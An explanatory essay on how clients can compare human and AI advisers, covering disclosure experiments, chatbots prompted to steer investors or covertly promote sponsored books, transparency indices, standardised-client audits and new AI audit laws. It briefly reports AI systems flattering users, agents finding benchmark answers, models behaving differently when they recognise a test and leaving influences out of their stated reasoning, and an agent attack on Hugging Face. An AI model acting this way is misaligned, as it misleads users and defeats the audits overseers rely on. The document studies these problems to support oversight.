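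The same can happen with advice. Suppose half of a town's financial planners give advice that is worth $300 to a client and costs $200 to prepare, and the other half give advice that is worth $50 and costs $20. Clients who can't tell the planners apart will pay at most $175, the average value. The good planners lose money at that price and leave, and clients who realise this will pay at most $50. If clients could recognise good advice, the good planners could charge $250 and both sides would gain.

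Many chatbots are free, so price matters less. But a company that spends heavily on finding severe errors gains little if users can't tell its chatbot from one whose maker skipped the tests.

### Choosing between AI systems of hidden quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, created a small market for lemons with 330 participants. Each person made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%.

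Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw accuracy labels. Every good system had a high label, but so did a third of the lemons, to represent systems that do well on tests and badly in use. If λ is the share of lemons, then

Chance that a system with a high label is good = (1 − λ) / ((1 − λ) + λ/3)

| Lemons among the ten systems | Expected accuracy of a random system | Chance that a high-label system is good | Expected accuracy of a high-label system |
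|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 67% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 25% | 34% |

The researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own. The label therefore makes the AI worth using when there are six lemons, but when there are nine, people should ignore even the systems with high labels.

Participants with labels used the AI about as often as those without, but they chose better systems. They got about 1.2 more decisions right out of ten when there were three lemons, and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the difference was not significant. Participants without labels learned very little about how common lemons were, even though they found out after every decision whether it was right.

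Another 30 people were offered nine poor systems and one good one, and could see which was good. They handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, so they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Full disclosure can help people choose the right adviser, but some will still prefer their own judgement.

The experiment fixed prices and had no real sellers, so it couldn't show whether good providers leave the market. Its low-quality advisers were also unrealistically bad. On a yes-or-no question, a client could be right 85% of the time by doing the opposite of what an adviser with 15% accuracy recommends.

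### When people learn how accurate an adviser is

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues tested a single adviser at a time in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024). They had 545 Americans read transcripts from a 1950s game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw GPT-4's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. About half of the participants learned the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

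| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess: accuracy hidden | Switched: accuracy disclosed | Change in own accuracy: hidden | Change: disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy expected it to be about 60%, whichever version they had. Disclosure therefore changed people's behaviour only when the actual accuracy was lower than that.

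With the worst adviser, only the group that didn't know the adviser's accuracy finished significantly less accurate than it started. But that group had started higher, so both groups finished at about the same accuracy, 26% without disclosure and 25% with it. The evidence that disclosure made people follow this adviser less is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved their answers. With the adviser that was 40% accurate, people who knew its accuracy finished ahead, at 44% compared with 38%.

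### Conflicts of interest in human advisers

An accuracy figure doesn't show whether the adviser profits from the recommendation. Regulators often require advisers to disclose such conflicts, expecting clients to discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested that expectation in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and estimated their value, using suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

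| What the adviser's pay rewarded | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | about $16 | about $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the advice more biased. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and earned less than they did without disclosure. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the expected discount, and that they felt freer to mislead people because they had warned them.

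The same researchers found a similar effect with house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but other experiments have had different results. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when clients could penalise the adviser. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found neither harm nor benefit. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers avoid the conflict, and most of those who would have had to disclose it chose to avoid it. Disclosure therefore seems most likely to backfire when the adviser can't avoid the conflict and the client can't penalise bad advice.

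A provider could instruct its chatbot to push harder to make up for people giving its advice less weight after a warning, even though the chatbot has no conscience that the warning could ease.

### Chatbots that steer investors

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether disclosure protects people from a chatbot with a conflict of interest. Each of the 2,300 investors decided how much to invest in every period, up to 100 units, and then chose between two funds that followed the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

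Someone who invests 45 units each time should choose A, because (45 − 2) × 0.91 is 39.1 and (45 − 6) × 0.97 is 37.8. Someone who invests 100 should choose B, because the same calculation gives 91.2 for B and 89.2 for A. Market movements affect both funds equally, so the better choice doesn't depend on the investor's attitude to risk.

The researchers randomly assigned each adviser a fund to promote. The chatbots, which ran on GPT-5 mini, were told to promote it, while the human advisers earned a commission if the investor chose it. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund.

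| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the other |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest mentioned | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Lay person on commission | 80% | 49% |
| Professional adviser on commission | 82% | 38% |

The model could easily have given good advice, since it picked the better fund in 99% of test cases when the researchers asked it neutrally. Telling investors about the bank's interest did not significantly change the chatbot's influence. The results for the professionals are less certain because they advised only 200 investors. The gap between them and the chatbots was not significant when they promoted the worse fund.

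Investors who could choose well on their own were also vulnerable to bad advice. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Judging by their satisfaction ratings, most would not have complained either. The neutral chatbot's average rating was 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

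However, the disclosure was vague. Investors learned that the bank might profit from their choice, but not how much or from which fund, so they couldn't tell which way the advice might be biased or correct for it.

### Advertising in AI assistants

A more specific disclosure might work better. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested labels that name the promoted products. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The table gives the average score.

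| How the participant shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

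The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The harm was probably small, because books sponsored at random are no worse than others. A chatbot that uses the same persuasion to sell an expensive fund could cost a client far more.

Sponsored books gained little from their position alone and much more from the chatbot's persuasion. An assistant that shows a labelled advertisement separately from its answer is therefore probably much less dangerous than one that argues for the sponsor in its answer. Salvi and colleagues report that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI assistants. Their experiment doesn't measure what those assistants do, since the models promoted books only because the researchers told them to.

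Users can partly defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, using twelve models. A prompt of roughly twenty words asking for a table removed the effect of sponsorship in every model. The paper highlights harmful sponsored products as an exception for policymakers, since neither user education nor comparison sites are likely to help there. The prompt also protects only people who think to use it.

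Some conflicts need a ban if even a clear label leaves most of the influence in place. Greubel and colleagues propose that a firm should not recommend a product when an equivalent one would always leave the client better off, unless the firm documents a reason specific to that client. The EU's main investment rules already go beyond disclosure by barring firms from rewarding staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a similar limit applies to programming a chatbot to favour a product.

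### What the public can look up now

Americans can look up a stockbroker for free on BrokerCheck, a register run by FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. It lists the broker's jobs, licences, customer disputes, disciplinary actions and some criminal charges. Egan, Matvos and Seru used these records to calculate advisers' misconduct rates. Brokers and investment advisers must also give ordinary clients Form CRS, a short summary of their services, fees and conflicts of interest. Neither source shows how often an adviser's recommendations were sound.

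For AI systems, the nearest equivalent is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model. It identifies the version and usually includes many test results, some of them unflattering, such as OpenAI's report that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. But the developer chooses the tests, and two developers' cards may have few in common.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models and how people use those models. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make some of the most popular chatbots, were in the middle group, which averaged 36. The top three companies sell mainly to businesses, and they may disclose more because business customers have staff who demand documents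 before they buy.

The average had been 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from changes in scoring, though Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) presents it as a decline in disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones harder to meet. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same caution but calls Meta's drop from 60 to 31 a significant loss of transparency. Some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

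A high score on the index doesn't mean that a model gives good advice. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests whose results it reports. This is the most useful finding for someone comparing advisers, because a model trained on the test questions may do much worse on a client's questions.

The EU's AI Act will require more disclosure. An amending law postponed the Act's original dates for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

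| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Publish a summary of a general-purpose model's training data | 2 August 2025 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Give accuracy figures and instructions for use, for listed high-risk uses such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| The same, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

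The accuracy figures go to the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, so a patient may never see them. Many advisers also fall outside the high-risk rules. Greubel and colleagues note that the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't expressly include personalised investment advice. The Act would require a bank's chatbot to tell a client that it is AI, but that duty doesn't cover whose interests the chatbot serves.

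Developers may also disclose nothing even when the law requires it. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the required summaries of training data by March 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but newer ones get no extra time. Cost is a poor excuse, since four of the five summaries that the researchers reviewed, mostly from small open-source teams, were good enough to pass.

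### A common statement

None of these documents lets a client compare a planner with a chatbot, but a short statement listing the same items for both could. The entries in the second column are invented.

| Line | Example | Can a human adviser fill it in today? | Can an AI provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or version, and date of test | Version 4.2, March 2026 | Name only | Yes |
| Cases tested | 400 real requests about pensions, drawn at random by an outside body | No | Partly, with cases the provider chose |
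| Error rate | 10% (95% interval 7% to 13%) | No | Partly, seldom for clients' own questions |
| Severe errors | None in 400, so probably below 0.75% | No | No |
| Consistency | Same advice both times in 92 of 100 repeated cases | No | No |
| Interests | Earns 1% a year on its own funds and recommended them in 240 of 400 cases | Partly, the fees but not the recommendations | Partly, the owner but seldom a business's hidden instructions |
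| Who checked | Name of the examiner and who paid for the test | Partly, for licences and qualifications | Partly, for some tests |

Neither kind of adviser can yet fill in the lines on severe errors and consistency. Researchers have measured severe errors and consistency for some AI models, but a client needs figures for the version she will use and for questions like hers. An AI provider could produce these within weeks by running the model on the 400 cases. A human planner would take far too long to judge that many alone, so her statement would have to give pooled figures for her firm or profession.

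The statement should stay short. In the lie-detection experiment, one accuracy figure was enough to make people rely less on a bad adviser. In the lemons experiment, even an imperfect label helped as long as lemons weren't too common. The line on interests should give the share of recommendations that benefit the adviser, because a general warning did not help the Bayreuth investors. The statement would mainly help clients choose an adviser beforehand, since the e-book labels barely weakened persuasion once a conversation had begun.

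### Selective reporting

In theory, advisers would fill in such a statement even if no law required it. If quality is easy to verify and disclosure costs nothing, the best adviser publishes her results to stand out. The second best then has to publish too, or clients will assume she is worse than she is, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that it often stops early, because sellers publish favourable facts and withhold the rest. For instance, makers of healthier food tend to provide nutrition labels voluntarily, while makers of less healthy food often don't.

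Selective reporting is the main threat to the common statement because it can mislead even when every figure is true. Suppose an AI adviser makes a severe error in 1% of cases, and its provider tests it on ten separate sets of 100 cases. The chance that a given set contains no severe errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance that at least one of the ten has none is about 99%. The provider can then publish "no severe errors in 100 cases", although the ten sets together probably contained about ten.

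A provider could also test five versions of a prompt and report only the best result, or leave out questions that the chatbot refused to answer. Human advisers can be selective too. A financial planner can show new clients only the portfolios that did well, and brokers can apply to have complaints deleted from BrokerCheck. A surgeon can improve her published death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Public report cards in health care led some providers to select lower-risk patients, according to the research that Erlei and colleagues review.

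Several rules would make this harder. Advisers should register each test before it starts and report the results of every registered test, including the bad ones. Someone else should choose the cases, and refusals should appear as a separate figure. The form should also have fixed lines, with "not tested" printed wherever an adviser has no result. Clients could then see that one chatbot has a figure for "Severe errors" and another was not tested, which the second chatbot's provider would not have volunteered.

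## Audits and incident records

Fixed forms and registered tests make it harder for advisers to hide bad results, but clients still have to trust whoever ran the tests. In an audit, someone other than the provider examines the adviser against stated criteria. In a standardised-client audit, trained people pose as ordinary clients with a scripted case, then score the advice they get. Auditors can use this method in almost the same way for human and AI advisers.

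### Scripted clients and financial advisers

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) used this method in *The Market for Financial Advice* to test whether US financial advisers correct their clients' mistakes. The auditors met advisers in the Boston area and claimed to own different portfolios (Washington Monthly, *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor*, 2012). Schoar said in a statement to Congress that many advisers live on the fees their clients generate, which can cause serious conflicts of interest.

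The researchers chose portfolios that set the client's interest against the adviser's in different ways.

| Portfolio the client claims to own | What the client needs | What would earn the adviser more |
|---|---|---|
| Funds picked for their recent high returns | A warning against chasing returns | Encouraging the habit |
| Shares in the client's employer | Advice to spread the money | Selling funds to replace the shares |
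| Very cheap, well-diversified index funds | Advice to change little | Selling funds with higher fees |

The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns. They also recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. Both kinds of advice were in the advisers' financial interest. Carelessness explains this pattern less well, since careless advisers might have approved the diversified portfolio too.

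The audit can't show that the advisers did this on purpose. They may have believed in expensive funds, as most of the Canadian advisers did, but the client loses the same amount either way.

Advisers also discouraged women from buying actively managed or international funds. That may have saved them some fees but left them less diversified. Mullainathan and colleagues hadn't designed the study to detect such differences, and a male and a female auditor differ in more than their sex. A firm result would require many men and women following the same script.

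The study is old, and the rules have since changed. At the time, US law required brokers to give "suitable" advice. *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief from ideas42, a behavioural research group that worked on the audit, calls that standard a vague guideline. Since 2020, brokers have had to act in the client's best interest when they recommend an investment. Repeating the Boston visits would show whether the new rule changed the advice clients get.

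### Standardised patients

Medical schools and health researchers call people trained to act as patients "standardised patients". Schools use them openly in examinations, while researchers can send them to clinics unannounced.

1. Doctors write the case, including what the patient reveals only if asked, and agree on a reference answer.
2. Actors rehearse until they all present the case the same way.
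3. The researcher assigns actors to clinics at random, and they visit as ordinary patients.
4. Each actor fills in a fixed checklist straight after the visit or makes a recording, if the law allows it.
5. Markers score the advice without knowing who gave it.

Clinics can agree to receive people posing as patients at some point over several months, without learning the dates. Afterwards, the researcher asks the doctors whether they suspected anyone, and can leave out the visits they identified.

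Actors can describe chest pain but can't produce a rash or a raised blood sugar, so the method suits cases where the advice depends mainly on what the patient says. They also need a believable way to refuse an injection, and every visit takes an appointment from a real patient.

### Putting the same scripts to an AI system

An auditor can use the same scripts with a chatbot by typing the client's opening words and giving the other facts only if the chatbot asks for them. The invented script below is based on the Boston study's third portfolio.

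| Part of the script | Content |
|---|---|
| Opening | "I have $60,000 in an index fund. Should I change anything?" |
| Revealed only if asked | The fund charges 0.05% a year, and the client owes $9,000 on a credit card at 22% interest |
| Sound advice | Keep a cheap, diversified fund, and use some of the money to clear the card |
| Bad advice | Move to a fund that charges 1.2% |

The more expensive fund would raise the client's fees from $30 to $720 a year, while the credit card costs about $1,980 a year in interest. An adviser who keeps the client in the cheaper fund but never asks about debts misses the larger loss. A test that gives the adviser all the facts at the start can't detect this failure.

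Twenty scripts, each with five wordings run ten times, would give the auditor 1,000 conversations. The wordings should come from real clients where possible. Suppose the chatbot never recommends the expensive fund after the opening above, but does so in six of ten runs when the client adds that her brother thinks index funds are for beginners. The average over the two wordings is 30%, but only clients who repeat a relative's opinion face the risk.

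A language model could play the client in most of these conversations, but people should do so in some, because simulated patients did better than real participants in the British trial of medical chatbots.

A thousand visits to human advisers would cost far more than a thousand tests of a chatbot. If each planner receives two visits, the audit gives a good estimate for planners as a group but provides little information about any one of them. The chatbot's result describes a single version of a single product, so a client choosing between a particular planner and that chatbot would still know much more about the chatbot.

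### Advisers that recognise a test

Human advisers may take extra care when they know they are being tested. Unannounced visits largely prevent this, but many comparisons with AI don't use them. The physicians who consulted with actors in the AMIE trials, for instance, presumably knew they were in a study and may have done better than they do on a busy afternoon.

A language model doesn't get tired, but it may respond differently to text that looks like a test. Test cases often give the facts in a tidy order, end with lettered options or include an implausible opportunity to misbehave. A model that gives cautious advice on such cases might give worse advice to someone who types a few misspelt lines.

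An auditor with access to real conversations can check whether a model behaves differently when tested by scoring a sample of them against the audit's criteria. Suppose 4% of the advice is harmful in the audit and 9% in real conversations about similar problems. The model may be reacting to signs of a test, or the real cases may be harder. Either way, the client should rely on the 9% figure. The model's written reasoning may mention that a case looks like a test, but the lack of such a mention proves little, since models often leave out what influenced their answers.

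For a fair comparison, human and AI advisers should be equally unaware of the test. If only the human advisers know about it, the result favours them.

### Results that expire

An audit result applies to the version the auditor tested. If a provider replaces its model every six weeks, an annual audit describes the current model for only about 12% of the year. Such an audit could have missed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

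The advice can also change while the model stays the same. A bank may rewrite its instructions to the chatbot, or the chatbot may start to search a different database. Every audit result should therefore describe the whole product, as well as giving the version and date. The auditor should rerun the scripts after each significant change; a rerun takes hours with a chatbot. If one script goes from ten sound answers in ten to four in ten, clients need to know, even if the average across all scripts has barely changed.

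Human advisers change more slowly than AI advisers, so their audit results usually stay valid for longer. These results can still go out of date. For example, a doctor might pass an audit one year and keep prescribing a treatment the next year after a trial has discredited it.

### Scripts that leak

Publishing the scripts makes an audit easier for others to check, but the scripts may then enter the training data of later models. A chatbot that searches the web could also find the reference answers during the test, as some agents did with the GAIA benchmark. Keeping the scripts secret only partly solves this, because the provider of a hosted chatbot receives every script the auditor types in. The auditor therefore also needs a contract that bars the provider from training on those conversations.

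Human advisers can also learn about a test from colleagues, which is why each firm's noise audit took place on a single day.

A reasonable compromise is to publish scripts after retiring them and write new ones for each round. The auditor can then test the same model on the old and new scripts. If it passes 92% of the old ones and 81% of the new ones, leakage may explain the gap. To rule out a difference in difficulty, the auditor can test both sets on a model whose training ended before the old scripts were published.

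### What the law requires auditors to examine

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* became law in July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers (companies that train the most powerful models), according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

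The annual audit checks whether the developer complies with the law, which mostly concerns catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The earlier version of the bill that one chamber passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, limits such incidents to three kinds: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from human control. If a chatbot gave thousands of patients the wrong dose, the error would almost certainly fall outside all three, and an auditor could correctly find the developer compliant while it was happening.

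California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. From 2029, the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone from selling or conducting certain AI audits without registering with the state. These audits assess the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. The companion law in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but explicitly leaves developers free not to use them.

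An earlier draft of SB 813 came closer to measuring advice. It defined an audit as a check of whether a system met the minimum "safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" in state law, so it would have covered the quality of advice only if another law had set a standard for it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also described a higher tier of standards for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum. The final law dropped both the definition and the higher tier.

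On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external assessment and oversight by a committee of its board. The external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies' audits may not be comparable even as audits of safety practices.

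The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, to check compliance with the Act and investigate EU-wide risks. It can also demand documents and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

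| Law or accord | Who must undergo an audit | What the auditor or regulator examines |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own safety framework |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Risks, using methods that the auditor proposes and the state reviews |
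| White House accord | Nobody by law, but the six companies have promised to | Whether safety controls work |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any provider the Commission decides to evaluate | Compliance with the Act and systemic risks |

None of the five requires anyone to measure how often a model gives sound advice; they concern the developer's safety practices. The AI Act's separate duty to give accuracy figures for high-risk uses comes closest, but it doesn't apply yet and leaves out many AI advisers. A patient who saw "independently audited" on a chatbot's website would therefore learn almost nothing about the quality of its medical advice.

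### What more access adds

Scripted clients can discover that an adviser pushes expensive funds, but they may not discover why. To find the reason, an auditor needs access to information that clients don't see.

| What the auditor can see | What it can reveal about an AI adviser | Nearest equivalent for a human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to scripted clients | How often the advice is sound | Visits by scripted clients |
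| Logs and standing instructions | Errors with real clients, and orders to favour a product | Client files and sales targets |
| Training information | Whether test cases leaked, and what the training rewarded | Course materials and pay scheme |
| Internal workings | Influences that the model's explanations leave out | None |
| Staff and internal messages | Whether the provider ignored a warning | The same, at the adviser's firm |

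The last row can matter as much as the technical ones. An auditor would have found the flattery in logs of the sycophantic GPT-4o, but could have learned only from internal records or staff that expert testers had doubts before the release.

Giving auditors more access also creates more risk for the provider and its clients, because logs contain private conversations and a leaked copy of the weights can't be recalled. The earlier Illinois text would give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But under the same text, the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict copying and even note-taking. An auditor who can't keep notes may find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later.

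The first row is the most useful for a client comparing advisers, and it requires the least cooperation from the provider. Deeper access is most useful after the scripts find a fault that someone must trace and correct.

### What makes an auditor independent

Money is the usual threat to an auditor's independence. The earlier Illinois text bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. SB 813 directs the state to consider whether auditors refuse such payment. But a developer can still choose its auditor, and an auditor that expects to be rehired has an incentive to be lenient even if its current fee is fixed. A regulator could remove that incentive by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all developers.

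An earlier version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of completing its audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit.

Auditors may also depend on a developer for resources. METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reposted by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Models in the same family may share blind spots, so this dependence is a technical weakness as well as a financial one. However, METR could hardly have investigated without OpenAI's cooperation, and few outside groups could spend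 $400,000 on one case.

Whoever chooses the test cases for an audit can decide its result. A provider that knows its chatbot is weak on pensions can suggest an audit of mortgage advice. The auditor should therefore draw cases from a list of questions that clients have asked, and keep those cases from the provider until the test is over. The same applies to a firm of human planners, which should not choose the branches that scripted clients visit.

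An auditor must also be free to publish. AB 1405 requires a fairly full report, including what the auditor couldn't examine, but the auditor has to give it only to the audited company. The earlier Illinois text is better for the public because it requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A provider may have good reason to redact a security weakness but not an error rate, so a contract for an audit of advice should let the auditor publish the error rate even if the provider objects.

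### Records of what went wrong

Audits test advisers on selected cases, while incident records document reported harm to real clients. For doctors, these records include complaints, malpractice claims and disciplinary action by medical boards. The US National Practitioner Data Bank collects malpractice payments and actions against licences, but patients can't use it to look up a particular doctor. Many state boards publish their own disciplinary decisions. All these records, like the misconduct records of financial advisers, miss harmed clients who never complain and include some mistaken claims.

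The public AI Incident Database relies heavily on press reports, so it is more likely to include a dramatic failure by a famous company than a thousand people who each saved too little for retirement on an AI's advice. Its entries also measure something different from malpractice claims, because a claim usually concerns one patient, while an entry about a faulty chatbot may concern everyone who used it that week.

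Reporting duties could fill some of the gaps. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. The earlier Illinois text defines a "critical safety incident" much more narrowly, mainly as stolen or altered model weights or a loss of control that injures someone, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. That definition would rarely cover harm to a patient who followed bad advice to stay at home. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

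The public would not see the Illinois reports either. The same text exempts them from freedom of information requests and provides for an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. The summary might show that incidents are becoming more common, but a client couldn't use it to choose between two developers' chatbots.

### Why counts need a denominator

Even complete records can't be compared without the number of consultations each one covers. The figures below are invented, and every complaint is assumed to be justified.

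| | Doctors | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints in a year | 40 | 120 |
| Consultations | 200,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Complaints per 100,000 consultations | 20 | 4 |
| Share of harmed clients who complain | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 |
| Clients harmed per 100,000 consultations | 100 | 200 |

The chatbot received three times as many complaints as the doctors, but only a fifth as many per consultation. If people harmed by the chatbot are much less likely to complain, perhaps because they don't know where to, it could still harm twice as many clients per consultation as the doctors do.

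The denominator needs a definition too. Someone who asks a chatbot about the same cough on three evenings has had three conversations about one problem, whereas a doctor might deal with it in one visit. Counting each problem once would be fairer, though a provider may not be able to link the conversations. Doctors may also see sicker patients, so the records should separate types of case. A provider could publish monthly totals of conversations by topic, such as medicines or symptoms, without revealing what any user typed.

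The share of harmed clients who complain is harder to find. A researcher could take a random sample of each adviser's consultations, follow up the clients, and count how many suffered harm and how many of those complained. Without such a study, incident records are a poor basis for ranking advisers, but they are very useful for writing audit scripts. If two families complain that a chatbot told a relative with diabetic ketoacidosis to wait for an appointment, an auditor can put that case to the chatbot in fifty wordings and have actors describe the same symptoms to nurses on a telephone advice line.
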